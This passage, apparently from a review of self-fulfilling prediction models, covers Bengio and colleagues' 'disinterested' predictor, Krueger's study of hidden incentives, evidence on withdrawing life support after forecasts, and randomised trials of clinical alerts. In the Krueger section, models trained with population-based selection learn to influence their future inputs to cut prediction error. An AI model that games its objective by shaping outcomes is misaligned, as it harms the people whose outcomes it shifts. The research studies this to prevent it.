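*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor that could answer questions about almost anything, including the effects of its own answers, and is meant to have no incentive to make its predictions come true. It learns from a fixed set of data. Its training may penalise it for assigning the wrong probability to an event, but must not reward or penalise it for what happens after people read its answers. Developers can add those later events to the data for a future version, but can't use them to grade the current one.

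Such a predictor could calculate that announcing a 30% risk would lead to a 30% risk, and that announcing 95% would lead to 95%. Both answers are self-consistent, so Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to separate software that follows explicit, audited criteria, such as preferring the answer with the lower predicted probability of harm. Under that criterion, the software would announce 30% at the hospital. If no answer is self-consistent, it can choose the one that comes closest.

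This moves the choice of outcome from the predictor to rules that people can inspect, but somebody still has to decide what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues call that an important and very difficult question and don't try to answer it. Their safeguard can also withhold an answer if giving it would make harm more likely than silence would. This assumes that silence is the cautious option, which is false at a hospital where doctors treat no one without a forecast.

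The proposal is still theoretical. Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, but the limit depends on how rare dangerous predictors are among those with a similar training error, and on how much training might favor them by accident. Nobody can directly compute either quantity in practice. The argument also does not cover harm from honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

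### Keeping the most accurate model

Training on fixed records removes the incentive, but someone could bring it back at a later stage. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested how that could happen. It distinguishes between an incentive that is present, because some behaviour would improve a system's performance, and one that is revealed, because the system's way of learning lets it discover that behaviour. A change in the training method can reveal an incentive that was already present.

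In their simplest test, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero. The best honest prediction is zero for each. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error in the current round but removes the other number's variance in the next, so it reduces total error in the long run if that variance is greater than 0.25.

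Systems trained in the ordinary way passed the test. Ordinary training adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error, and a prediction of zero gives the lowest current error. Krueger's group then added an outer loop, called population-based training, which trains many copies of the system side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and slightly varies the settings that control how they learn. Copies that had predicted above 0.5 now faced an easier task and had lower errors, so the loop kept them. Systems trained with this loop often failed the test, although their performance was still measured only by prediction error.

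The researchers found the same pattern in a simulated news recommender that predicted what users would click on. With the outer loop, users' interests drifted earlier, faster and further. The mix of users also changed more at the same level of accuracy.

Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving each copy to a different simulated environment at every step, so that it wouldn't benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

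People can take the place of the outer loop by choosing between models. Suppose a health system buys two models for the patients in the first example. One learned from the records of a hospital that treated everyone, so it predicts a 30% risk of death. The other learned from a hospital that treated no one, so it predicts 95%. Neither model has any incentive to influence anyone. The health system tries each model for a year at a different hospital, with similar patients and the same 50% rule, and keeps the one with the lower error. The first model's error is 0.21 and the second's is 0.0475, so the health system adopts the second everywhere, and deaths at the first hospital rise from 30 to 95 per hundred patients.

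Choosing by AUC can have the same result, since in the radiotherapy example the policy with more deaths had the higher AUC. Bengio and colleagues rule out this kind of selection for their own predictor, whose developers may not choose among versions by comparing errors measured after deployment.

The damage from such choices depends on how often people make them and how many models they choose from. A health system that chooses once between two models can only pick up an effect that one of them already has by chance. A company that releases many variants, keeps the most accurate and bases the next variants on those is much closer to Krueger's outer loop, and small effects could build up over the rounds. Krueger's evidence comes from simulations built to contain the incentive, so it shows that selection can work this way, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

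Health systems can avoid the problem by comparing models on patients whose care none of the models has influenced. Comparing only calibration would remove the advantage a model gets when outcomes are certain, but it wouldn't distinguish the two models in the example, since each is perfectly calibrated at the hospital that uses it. Comparing death rates would distinguish them immediately, provided the two hospitals had similar patients.

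## Has harm of this kind been observed in practice?

The best evidence of harm comes from doctors' own forecasts, not from prediction models. After a cardiac arrest or a severe brain injury, doctors often end life support because they expect a poor outcome, and some of the patients who then die would probably have recovered. To show that a prediction model had done similar harm, researchers would have to establish that its predictions were accurate and that acting on them made outcomes worse.

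### Forecasts that end treatment

When the heart stops, the brain goes short of oxygen. According to *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest*, more than 80% of patients revived after a cardiac arrest outside hospital are in a coma an hour later, and about half still are after 72 hours. Doctors then judge who is likely to wake. If they expect a patient never to wake, or to wake only with severe brain damage, they and the family may decide to withdraw life-sustaining treatment, such as a ventilator. In the United States, withdrawal of treatment is the most common cause of death after cardiac arrest, and it happens to between 40% and 80% of comatose survivors.

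Such decisions are also common after head injuries. *Clinical outcomes and end-of-life treatment in 596 patients with isolated traumatic brain injury* reports that 29% of patients at two Dutch trauma centres died in hospital, and that 71% of these deaths followed the withdrawal of treatment. *Burying our mistakes* cites several studies in which doctors' decisions to limit treatment correlated strongly with their belief that the patient was unlikely to survive. Doctors can also limit treatment less visibly, by not using a ventilator, not monitoring pressure inside the skull or not operating.

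Decisions therefore do follow forecasts, but it is much harder to tell whether the forecasts were right. Suppose doctors believe that patients with a certain finding on a brain scan have no hope of waking, and withdraw treatment from all 100 patients who have it. If ten of them would have woken with continued treatment, the records still show 100 deaths, and the finding seems to predict death perfectly. Doctors who see these outcomes will become more confident in the finding, and a model trained on the records will also predict death for patients who have it.

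The number of patients who die without anyone knowing whether they could have recovered can be very large. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,391 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest and were treated at one centre in Pittsburgh between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and another 340 either met the criteria for brain death or left hospital still unresponsive. The other 1,431 died in circumstances that left it unclear whether more treatment could have saved them. The highest possible recovery rate therefore lies between 26%, if none of the 1,431 could have recovered, and 86%, if all of them could have. The records alone aren't enough to narrow that range.

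### Asking experts

Elmer's group asked 38 international experts to judge the 1,431 uncertain deaths. In 867 cases, doctors had withdrawn treatment because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 564 patients had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The researchers included them because doctors might have withheld treatment, such as dialysis, from patients they thought would not recover. The researchers excluded patients whose treatment ended solely because of instructions they had given in advance.

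Experts reviewed cases by video call in groups of three or four. They saw the original brain scans and recordings of brain activity, and could ask for more details from the patient's record. Each expert then independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if treatment had continued. The table shows how often they thought recovery was possible.

| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert put it this high | Every expert put it this high |
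|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 patients (63.8%) | 227 patients (15.9%) |
| 5% or more | 443 patients (31.0%) | 70 patients (4.9%) |
| 10% or more | 203 patients (14.2%) | 18 patients (1.3%) |

The researchers' main result, 63.8%, is the share of patients to whom at least one expert gave a 1% or greater chance of recovery. It doesn't mean that nearly two thirds of the patients would have recovered, or even that most experts thought they might, since the median estimate was below 1%. The figure also depends on how many experts review each case, because it counts only the most optimistic estimate. If three experts each independently gave an estimate of 1% or more in 29% of cases, at least one would do so in 64% of cases.

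More importantly, the experts often disagreed with each other. In almost half the cases, their highest and lowest estimates were at least two steps apart on a seven-step scale, such as "under 1%" and "5% to 10%". A family might therefore hear from one specialist that there is no realistic hope and from another that there is a small chance.

Nobody can check these estimates against what would have happened. The cases also included 30 patients who had recovered. The experts weren't told the outcome, and none of them put any of these patients' chances at 25% or less. Experts also gave much the same answers when they saw 34 cases again at least a year later. These checks show that experts can recognise patients with good prospects and are consistent, but not that they can tell a 1% chance from a 5% one.

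The estimates may well be too low. The experts knew that the patients in the uncertain group had died, and their experience came from a field where doctors seldom learn what would have happened with longer treatment. Experts who worked at the treating hospital gave lower estimates than outsiders, possibly because they shared its habits, although Elmer and colleagues point out that outsiders may have been less certain about an unfamiliar hospital.

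The timing of treatment withdrawal is also a concern. A quarter of withdrawals for poor neurological outlook came within 37 hours of the cardiac arrest. At 37 hours, more than half of the patients who later recovered were still unconscious. Half of the withdrawals came within 76 hours, but a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake.

### Comparing similar patients

Researchers can also look for patients who resembled those who died but whose treatment continued. They usually do this with a propensity score, in this case the estimated probability that doctors will withdraw treatment from a patient, given the patient's characteristics. They pair each patient whose treatment ended with one who had a similar score but stayed on treatment, and use the second patient's outcome to estimate what might have happened to the first if treatment had continued.

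In *Early withdrawal of life support after resuscitation from cardiac arrest is common*, May, Ruthazer and colleagues (2019) used this method for patients who had treatment withdrawn early. All of those patients died, but 21% of the matched patients had a good outcome. The researchers also estimated that 19% of the patients who died would have had a good outcome without early withdrawal.

If the comparison is fair, withdrawing treatment early prevented a good recovery in nearly one in five of these patients. But doctors see signs in their patients that a database doesn't record. Suppose half of the patients whose treatment ended had an unrecorded sign of hopeless brain damage, and none of the matched patients did. Then only the other half could have recovered, and early withdrawal would have prevented a good recovery in about 10% of patients.

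*Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Sanders et al., 2024) applied the same method to head injuries, using data from TRACK-TBI, a large American study of traumatic brain injury. TRACK-TBI included 1,392 intensive care patients at 18 trauma centres, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Brain injured patients may be taken off life support too soon* (2024). Ninety patients had died after doctors withdrew treatment, more than 30% of them within three days of the injury. The researchers found matches for 80 of them.

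Six months after the injury, outcomes were known for 56 of the matched patients. Thirty-one had died even though their treatment had continued. More than 30% of the survivors had regained at least partial independence. Of the 25 people still alive, that is at least 8, or about one in seven of the 56.

The results varied greatly with how likely withdrawal had been. Among matched patients with the highest estimated likelihood of withdrawal (27% to 70%), nobody had regained partial independence by six months. By twelve months, two had become independent, with some limits on their work, leisure or relationships. Recovery can therefore come too late for a six-month study to record it, and much too late to inform a decision in the first week. UPMC's *Timing of recovery after severe traumatic brain injury* (2026) describes a newer comparison that follows patients for two years.

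The oldest and most severely injured patients formed a separate group, all of whom died within seven days of the injury. Matching can reveal little about such patients if doctors almost never continue their treatment. The radiotherapy centre faced the same obstacle after it stopped treating fast-growing tumours. Sanders and colleagues think that a substantial proportion of the patients who died might have survived with at least partial independence, but they also stress that death or severe disability is common when withdrawal is likely.

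### Where doctors rarely withdraw treatment

South Korea offers a more direct test, because doctors there seldom withdraw life support. *External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest* (Youn, Park and colleagues, 2022) used a registry of 1,373 Korean patients, only 12 of whom had life support withdrawn. On the fourth day after their cardiac arrest, 660 patients were still unconscious without sedatives or muscle relaxants to explain it. Six months later, 108 of them (16%) could manage daily life independently, 25 were conscious but severely disabled, 76 were in a coma or vegetative state, and 451 had died.

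These records show how often each warning sign is wrong when doctors continue treatment despite it. The table covers the patients who later had a good outcome.

| Warning sign | Patients with a good outcome who had the test | Patients among them with the warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| No pupil or corneal reflexes | 71 | 0 |
| No response in the brain to nerve stimulation | 18 | 0 |
| Severely abnormal brain activity (EEG) | 43 | 0 |
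| High blood level of a protein released by damaged nerve cells | 56 | 3 |
| Widespread damage on a CT scan | 99 | 9 |
| Widespread damage on an MRI scan | 50 | 0 |

Nine people recovered well after a CT scan appeared to show widespread brain damage. If they had been at a hospital that withdrew treatment because of such scans, all nine would have died, and the scans' predictions of a poor outcome would all have been correct.

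Youn and colleagues tested, in Korea, a European guideline that treats a poor outcome as likely only if a patient has at least two warning signs. It did not predict a poor outcome for any patient who recovered well, and it identified 58% of those who didn't. Earlier studies of a previous version also found no false predictions of a poor outcome, but they took place where doctors could withdraw treatment, so the predictions might have helped cause the outcomes. The Korean result is much better evidence that the forecasts are accurate. A forecast can influence a patient's outcome and still have been correct, as it probably is for most patients with several of these signs.

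The guideline gave no clear forecast for about 340 of the 660 patients, and 108 of that group, almost a third, recovered well. Finding no mistakes in 108 patients is also compatible with a true error rate of up to 3.4%. Many patients didn't have every test, and only 150 had the nerve stimulation test.

The Korean data may have the same problem. Elmer and colleagues warn that doctors who never formally withdraw treatment may still treat patients less intensively if they think the outlook is poor. If some of the 451 deaths followed such decisions, even these figures understate how many people could recover.

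In another analysis of the same registry, *Late Awakening Is Common in Settings Without Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Therapy* (2022), the Korean Hypothermia Network's investigators studied whether and when 1,145 patients woke after doctors had kept their body temperature low to protect the brain. Of these patients, 477 woke, 116 of them more than 72 hours after doctors had finished warming them up again. Two thirds of these late wakers (78) had a good outcome. The chance of waking fell with time, so long unconsciousness is a bad sign, but it does not prove that a patient will never wake.

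Treatment can make a patient look worse than they are. *Differentiating Late Awakeners from Non-Awakeners in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors* reports that about one in ten patients who were comatose after 72 hours eventually recovered. The study's hospital mainly used the sedative midazolam, which can build up in the body during a long infusion, especially when the patient is cold. The researchers suspect that leftover sedation explains part of the delay in waking. A doctor who mistook the effects of sedation for brain damage might withdraw treatment and never discover the error.

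### How much harm do these forecasts do?

Together, these studies strongly suggest that some patients who die after treatment ends would have survived and regained consciousness if it had continued. Estimates of how many would have recovered differ widely, from a median expert estimate of below 1% to about one in five in the matched comparison of patients with early withdrawal.

Part of the difference comes from which patients each study included. Elmer's study included people who died of organ failure or a second cardiac arrest, whose chances were poor for reasons unrelated to the brain. May's study looked only at early withdrawal, when the signs are least reliable. The methods also tend to err in opposite directions. Experts who know that a patient died are likely to underestimate that patient's chances, while matching is likely to overestimate them if doctors withdrew treatment for good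 reasons that nobody recorded.

Some patients would also not consider an earlier death a worse outcome. Elmer's group counted patients as recovered if they were conscious when they left hospital, even if they depended on others for care. Some people would refuse months of intensive care for a small chance of that recovery. Elmer and colleagues emphasise that a family can reasonably choose to end treatment even when recovery is possible. The harm arises when a family who would have continued treatment agrees to stop because the forecast was too pessimistic.

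Deaths that follow bleak forecasts can then lead doctors to make more of them. The Harvard Gazette describes this cycle in head injuries, where withdrawing treatment adds to poor outcomes, which leads doctors to withdraw treatment from more patients. The studies of individual deaths support the first step but don't directly test the second. To establish the second, researchers would need to show that doctors became more pessimistic because of deaths that followed their own decisions to withdraw treatment.

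### Artificial intelligence and futile treatment

Researchers are debating whether AI should help make these forecasts. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* that it could, under certain conditions. Doctors call a treatment futile when it has too little chance of helping, or when the life it could preserve would be of very poor quality. Families often disagree, and hospitals have no accepted definition to settle the dispute.

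Prince and colleagues base their case for AI largely on human error. Doctors' forecasts near the end of life are often inaccurate, and relatives misjudge what the patient would want in between a third and a half of cases. One model might better estimate the chance of survival, and another might predict the patient's wishes from what they had written or chosen in the past. Neither model could determine how small a chance is too small. Prince and colleagues consider thresholds such as 1% or 0.1% arbitrary, because someone who will otherwise certainly die may reasonably want to take a tiny chance.

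They accept that AI could worsen the problem of self-fulfilling forecasts. A model might learn from deaths that its own predictions had helped to cause, and a widely used model could affect many more patients than one pessimistic doctor. As a partial remedy, they suggest giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. Developers could also look for patients whose doctors had no AI forecast, or who were treated despite a forecast that they would do badly. They think AI might then be no more prone to this problem than doctors are.

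That is a low standard if doctors' forecasts are already distorting the records. Suppose 20% of a group of patients would recover if treatment continued, but doctors withdraw it from 90% of them, none of whom recover. The other 10% recover at the 20% rate, so the records show a recovery rate of 2% for the whole group. A model trained on those records predicts 2% and is perfectly calibrated. If the hospital then declares treatment futile when the predicted chance of recovery is below 5%, doctors withdraw it from everyone in the group, and nobody recovers. Removing outcomes influenced by AI from the training data would not have helped, because AI had not influenced any of them.

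Using only patients whose treatment continued would give the correct 20% in this example. In practice, doctors would probably continue treatment for the strongest patients, so the model would be too optimistic about the rest, as with ECMO.

Prince and colleagues also propose that a model should be more accurate than doctors before anyone uses it for these decisions, and suggest testing it in real use. This is sensible for most predictions, but it can mislead here because a model could be accurate by predicting which patients doctors will give up on, since those patients die. Testing it on the ward wouldn't expose this if doctors withdrew treatment from the patients with the lowest scores.

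The origin of the data matters for the same reason. Prince and colleagues note that most data used to train medical AI come from the United States, and they recommend training and testing models on local patients. American hospitals often withdraw treatment after a cardiac arrest, but Korean hospitals rarely do. A model trained on American records could therefore predict low chances of survival for Korean patients because American hospitals withdrew treatment from similar patients.

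Prince's group would leave the final decision to doctors or courts. This protects patients only if the doctors or courts sometimes overrule the model, and they have little reason to if its record looks excellent. They could judge a low score better if they knew how many of the deaths it was based on followed the withdrawal of treatment.

In *The PALLI-AI Framework*, Mora-Delgado, Rivas Jiménez and Lojo-Cruz (2026) propose a 22-item checklist for AI tools in palliative care and name the "self-fulfilling prognosis" as one of the failures it should catch. They also want developers to state whether a tool pushes doctors towards comfort care or towards more intervention, because near the end of life needless treatment adds suffering and premature withdrawal of treatment can hasten death.

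None of the four published studies assessed with the checklist reported a safeguard against self-fulfilling forecasts. Four studies are too few to describe the field, and only some of the tools were built to predict anything. One helped with documentation and another monitored symptoms. The tools may also have had safeguards that the studies didn't describe, but a hospital choosing a tool from such papers would have no way to know.

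The case against using AI in decisions about whether treatment is futile is currently based on reasoning and on the observed effects of human forecasts. These are good reasons for caution, but they aren't evidence that an AI forecast has caused avoidable deaths.

### An accurate model that changed little

An accurate model used in Wisconsin schools seems to have done little good or harm. The state's early-warning system predicts which pupils are likely to drop out, so that schools can help them in time. Perdomo and colleagues evaluated the system in 2023 and found that it ranked pupils well by their risk of dropping out but had little or no effect on graduation.

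The researchers estimated the effect by comparing pupils whose scores fell just above or just below a cut-off between risk categories, a method called regression discontinuity. These pupils have almost the same predicted risk, but their schools see different labels. If the label prompts effective help, pupils just inside the higher-risk category should graduate slightly more often than those just outside it.

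The comparison gives good evidence about the label but weaker evidence about the system as a whole. If teachers responded to the scores themselves, they would have treated pupils just above and just below the cut-off alike, and the comparison would not have shown any resulting benefit or harm. It also gives little evidence about pupils with very high scores, who may have received much more attention.

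The most likely explanation for the small effect is that a warning doesn't come with guidance on how to help or the means to do so. The Wisconsin system's predictions might have become self-fulfilling if teachers had given up on pupils with poor scores, or self-defeating if they had helped those pupils to graduate. The evidence suggests that neither happened on a large scale, at least near the cut-offs.

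### Does any case meet the full definition?

Van Amsterdam and colleagues define a harmful self-fulfilling model as one that leaves a group of people worse off than before while its AUC holds steady or rises. Showing that a model has done this requires comparing outcomes before and after its deployment.

None of the cases described here meets that definition. Forecasts after cardiac arrest come closest, because doctors act on them, patients die as a result, and the deaths then seem to confirm the forecasts. But most of these forecasts are human judgements that have no deployment date, so there is no earlier policy to compare them with. Their accuracy also varies. Forecasts based on a CT scan alone were wrong for nine patients, while those based on a combination of signs were wrong for none.

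None of the prediction models is a clear example of this kind of harm, for different reasons. The Wisconsin system was accurate, but nobody has shown that it did harm. Epic's first sepsis model was not accurate before treatment began. The health-cost algorithm did harm because it was designed to predict the wrong outcome. Researchers decided against using the pneumonia models on patients. The ECMO example from Balcarcel and colleagues and the radiotherapy centre are both hypothetical.

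The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that such harm is rare. A hospital that introduces a model for all its patients at once has no one to compare them with, and the harm may make the model look more accurate when the hospital checks it. The deaths after cardiac arrest don't measure how much harm prediction models have done, but they do show that people can act on a forecast, cause the outcome it predicted and take that outcome as confirmation. That is reason enough to look for the same pattern wherever a model helps decide who gets treatment.

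## What do randomised trials of prediction models show?

A randomised trial provides a comparison group, which a hospital lacks when it introduces a model for everyone at once. The results so far are mixed. One large trial of a warning system reported fewer deaths, but several others found no clear effect on patients. A trial of kidney alerts found more deaths at two of its six hospitals, although the alerts were correct.

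### What to randomise

Researchers can test whether using a model helps by running it on every patient, showing its predictions to staff for only a random half, and comparing outcomes between the two halves. If 20% of high-risk patients die when staff see the predictions and 25% die when they don't, while 3% of low-risk patients die either way, showing the predictions prevents five deaths per hundred high-risk patients. Comparing high-risk with low-risk patients would show only that sicker people die more often. Comparing patients whose doctors followed the prediction with those whose doctors ignored it would also be misleading, because doctors have reasons for ignoring predictions.

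Randomising individual patients is the simplest method, but the same doctor may see predictions for some patients and not for others. If doctors learn from the predictions what to look for, patients in the comparison group benefit too, and the measured effect shrinks. Some interventions, such as a weekly email about a doctor's habits, can't be split between patients. Researchers therefore often randomise clusters of patients, grouped by doctor, ward or hospital.

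Clusters make a trial larger, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes and each adds less information. The number of patients needed is multiplied by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per cluster and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clusters. With 100 patients per ward and a ρ of only 0.01, the trial needs almost twice as many patients.

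In a stepped-wedge trial, every cluster starts without the model, and the clusters switch to it in random order until all of them have it. Hospitals like this design because no cluster goes without the model permanently. But most of the data from the model's use come late in the trial, so researchers must separate its effect from everything else that changed over time.

### Correct alerts and more deaths

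Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested a pop-up alert at six American hospitals. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, which doctors recognise from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The injury has no symptoms of its own, and staff often miss it. The alert detects an injury that has already happened and doesn't forecast anything, so it is correct almost by definition. Laboratory errors triggered it wrongly in 11 of 6,030 patients. The trial therefore tested the effect of giving staff correct information.

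The researchers randomised patients rather than doctors, because many clinicians look after each hospital patient. In the comparison group, the software recorded alerts that nobody saw. The main outcome was worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days. It occurred in 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without, a relative risk of 1.02. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, was 0.93 to 1.13.

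The hospitals differed, however. The table shows deaths within 14 days.

| Hospitals | Deaths with alerts | Deaths with usual care | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |
| All six | 272 of 3,059 (8.9%) | 265 of 2,971 (8.9%) | about 1.0 |

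The non-teaching hospitals had about 27 more deaths with alerts than they would have had at their usual-care death rate. The teaching hospitals had about 27 fewer, so the two differences cancel out almost exactly.

Two findings give reason to take the harm seriously. The death rate without alerts at the non-teaching hospitals matched their rate in the two years before the trial, so it was not unusually low. Adjusting for differences between the patients lowered the relative risk to 1.58 but didn't eliminate the increase. However, Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare hospitals but only thought of dividing them into teaching and non-teaching after seeing the results. They also couldn't explain the extra deaths. Clinicians ordered intravenous fluids slightly more often after an alert, but fluids, drugs and kidney consultations did not account for the difference, nor did the number of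 other alerts. The researchers regard the finding as a hypothesis for further study.

The ethics boards had waived patients' consent because they considered the alerts unlikely to affect anyone's welfare. A safety board checked the results four times during the trial, but its analyses combined all six hospitals, so it could easily have missed an increase in deaths at two of them.

### Forecasting death in cancer patients

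Forecasts of death more closely resemble the cases where doctors withdraw treatment because they expect a poor outcome. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied 20,506 patients at nine cancer clinics in one American health system. A model flagged patients whose predicted risk of dying within six months was at least 10%. By the end of the study, 35% of the flagged patients had died, compared with 3% of the others.

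The aim was to get oncologists to talk with these patients about their illness and their wishes. Each week the oncologists received a list of flagged patients with upcoming appointments and an email comparing how often they and their colleagues held such conversations. They also got a text message on the morning of each appointment. Clinics started the programme in random order, and all had started by week 17 of the 40-week study.

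Conversations took place at 3.4% of appointments with flagged patients before the change and 13.5% afterwards (adjusted odds ratio 2.62, 95% interval 1.84 to 3.72). Among patients who died, the share who received chemotherapy or immunotherapy in their last 14 days fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. The shares who died in hospital, received intensive care near the end of life or entered a hospice did not clearly change.

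The change in conversations is convincing, but the size of the fall in late treatment is much less certain. The raw percentages correspond to an odds ratio of about 0.70, and the adjusted ratio is 0.25 (0.11 to 0.57). Much of the apparent effect therefore depends on adjusting for time and for differences between clinics, but there were only about 12 weeks when some clinics were using the system and others were not.

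The trial doesn't establish whether predicting death affected survival, because Manz and colleagues don't compare survival between the groups and measured late treatment only in patients who died. If stopping chemotherapy shortened some patients' lives or spared others fatal side effects, these results wouldn't show it.

The trial does not isolate the effect of the predictions either. Conversations also became more common with patients the model had not flagged, rising from 0.9% to 3.0% of their appointments. The text messages didn't cover those patients, so the comparison with colleagues probably accounts for part of the change. To measure what the predictions added, researchers would need to send the same reminders about patients chosen in some other way.

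### A warning system built on nurses' concern

The most favourable result comes from CONCERN, a model that estimates whether a hospital patient will deteriorate in the next 24 hours. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to check more often and write more notes. The model uses this pattern in their records to show doctors and nurses a green, yellow or red icon. The prediction is of little use to the nurses whose concern it reflects, but it alerts doctors who may not share that concern yet.

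*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in 74 wards and intensive care units at four hospitals, covering 60,893 patient stays. Units were randomly assigned to display the system's warning score or not. There were 181 deaths in units that displayed the score and 265 in units that didn't. The NEJM Journal Watch summary gives these as 0.55% and 0.95% of stays, or one death prevented for every 250 patients. After adjustment, the risk of death at any given time was 36% lower with the score (hazard ratio 0.644, 95% interval 0.532 to 0.778). Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more likely (1.249, 1.093 to 1.426), possibly because doctors were acting on the warnings.

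The adjustment matters because the comparison group happened to include more intensive care units (12 compared with 9), where patients are more likely to die. A more serious problem is that the researchers followed each patient only until the first bad event, so they did not count deaths that came after an emergency transfer to intensive care.

Suppose 120 of every 10,000 patients die whether or not staff see the score (the figures here are invented). If staff don't see it, 25 patients die after an emergency transfer and 95 die without one. If staff do see it, doctors transfer more patients, and 45 die after a transfer and 75 without one. The analysis would show a fall from 95 deaths to 75, although 120 patients died either way.

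Rossetti and colleagues also excluded patients who chose comfort care or asked not to be resuscitated before any such event. If the warnings prompted conversations like those in the cancer clinics, the analysis would have excluded more dying patients from the units that displayed the score. The benefit could still be real despite both problems, and only a large shift in transfers or exclusions would produce a 36% reduction. Counting every death among all patients admitted to the two groups of units would resolve both problems.

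### What a null result can mean

Other trials of warning systems have been less encouraging. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, software either sent a rapid response team its warnings about patients on eight wards or hid them. Among the 571 patients, 17.8% of those whose warnings reached the team went to intensive care, compared with 18.2% of those whose warnings were hidden.

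Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) combined the randomised evidence up to July 2026 in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*. For warnings from prediction models, they estimate an odds ratio for death of 1.22 (95% interval 0.61 to 2.31). That interval includes a large benefit, no effect and a doubling of the odds of death, and they have very low confidence in the estimate. The estimate doesn't include CONCERN's result, which is a hazard ratio and can't be combined directly with odds ratios. They also cite a later correction to the CONCERN trial, so the CONCERN figures above, which come from a preprint, may not be final.

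An interval this wide leaves the question open. When a trial is large enough to rule out an important average effect, the next thing to check is whether staff responded to the predictions. If they gave the same care in both groups, the model could not have helped or harmed patients, and presenting its predictions differently might change the result.

In *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) randomised 2,208 patients with kidney injury. Staff who received the alert and a set of recommended measures diagnosed and treated the condition more often. Kidney function and other outcomes did not improve, even though staff had acted on the alerts. The most likely explanation is that the additional care didn't help, in which case a more accurate alert would only have led to more of it.

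Benefit in some patients can also cancel harm in others, as may have happened in Wilson's trial. Looking for such differences afterwards is risky, because if a trial is divided into enough subgroups, one will look harmed or helped by chance. The first randomised trial of kidney alerts found no overall effect, but an analysis of it described in the review *For Whom the Bell Tolls* suggested that alerts might most benefit older patients, women and people whose creatinine was low to begin with. When Wilson and colleagues compared such groups in their larger trial, the alert had much the same effect in all of them. The difference between teaching and non-teaching hospitals also needs testing in new hospitals before anyone relies on it.

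### When the model has changed since the trial

A trial evaluates one version of a model, used by particular staff. Developers may release a new version before the results appear, and a hospital can't run a new trial for every update.

Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, propose a way to learn something about a new version of a model from a trial of the old one. They run the new version on the trial's patients and compare its predictions with those that staff received. The recorded outcomes are informative for patients whose predictions match. For the other patients, nobody knows what would have happened with the new version, so the method calculates a highest and lowest possible value.

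In an invented example, a trial tests a model that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, and the model is then updated. The old and new versions agree on 90% of the trial's patients, and 90% of those patients survived. The versions disagree on the other 10% of patients, and 80% of those survived under the old version. Overall survival was therefore 81% + 8% = 89%. If staff trust both versions equally, the patients on whom the versions agree would still contribute 81 percentage points under the new version. The remaining patients could contribute anything from 0 to 10 points, so overall survival with the new version would be between 81% and 91%.

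Zhang's group narrow this range by assuming that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. Suppose the two versions disagree in 10% of all cases, and later tests show that the new version was right in 8% and the old one in the other 2%.

| Patients | Lowest contribution to survival | Highest contribution to survival |
|---|---|---|
| Versions agree (90%) | 81.0 points | 81.0 points |
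| Only the new version is right (8%) | 6.4 points | 8.0 points |
| Only the old version is right (2%) | 0 points | 1.6 points |
| All patients | 87.4% | 90.6% |

In the second row, survival can't be lower than the 80% recorded under the old version's wrong diagnosis. In the third row, it can't be higher than the 80% recorded under the old version's right diagnosis. The range is now about a third as wide, but it still includes the old version's 89%, so the new version could still lead to more deaths even though it is right four times as often where the two disagree.

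The full method also accounts for how much doctors trust a model. Doctors are more likely to follow a model that performs well on patients like theirs, so Zhang and colleagues assume that its correct predictions help more and its mistakes do more harm. They describe ways to test these assumptions against trial data. For example, if two tested models disagreed and patients did worse under the one that was right, the assumption about correct predictions would be false. Passing such a test doesn't prove an assumption true. So far, the researchers have demonstrated the method only in a simulation.

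The kidney alerts give some reason to doubt the assumption that correct information does no harm. Another assumption is that a prediction doesn't change the "true label", the answer it is judged against. This is reasonable for a diagnosis such as pneumonia, but not for a prognosis, because treatment can change the label.

At the radiotherapy centre, 20 of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours survive only if they are treated. These patients have no single true label, because the model's prediction determines whether they are treated and so whether they live. If a trial recorded their deaths after the model predicted death, it would label them "died", and a new model that also predicted death would count as correct. The method would then assume that predicting death could not have left these patients worse off than predicting survival, although they would have lived if the model had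 predicted survival.

### Randomising the predictions themselves

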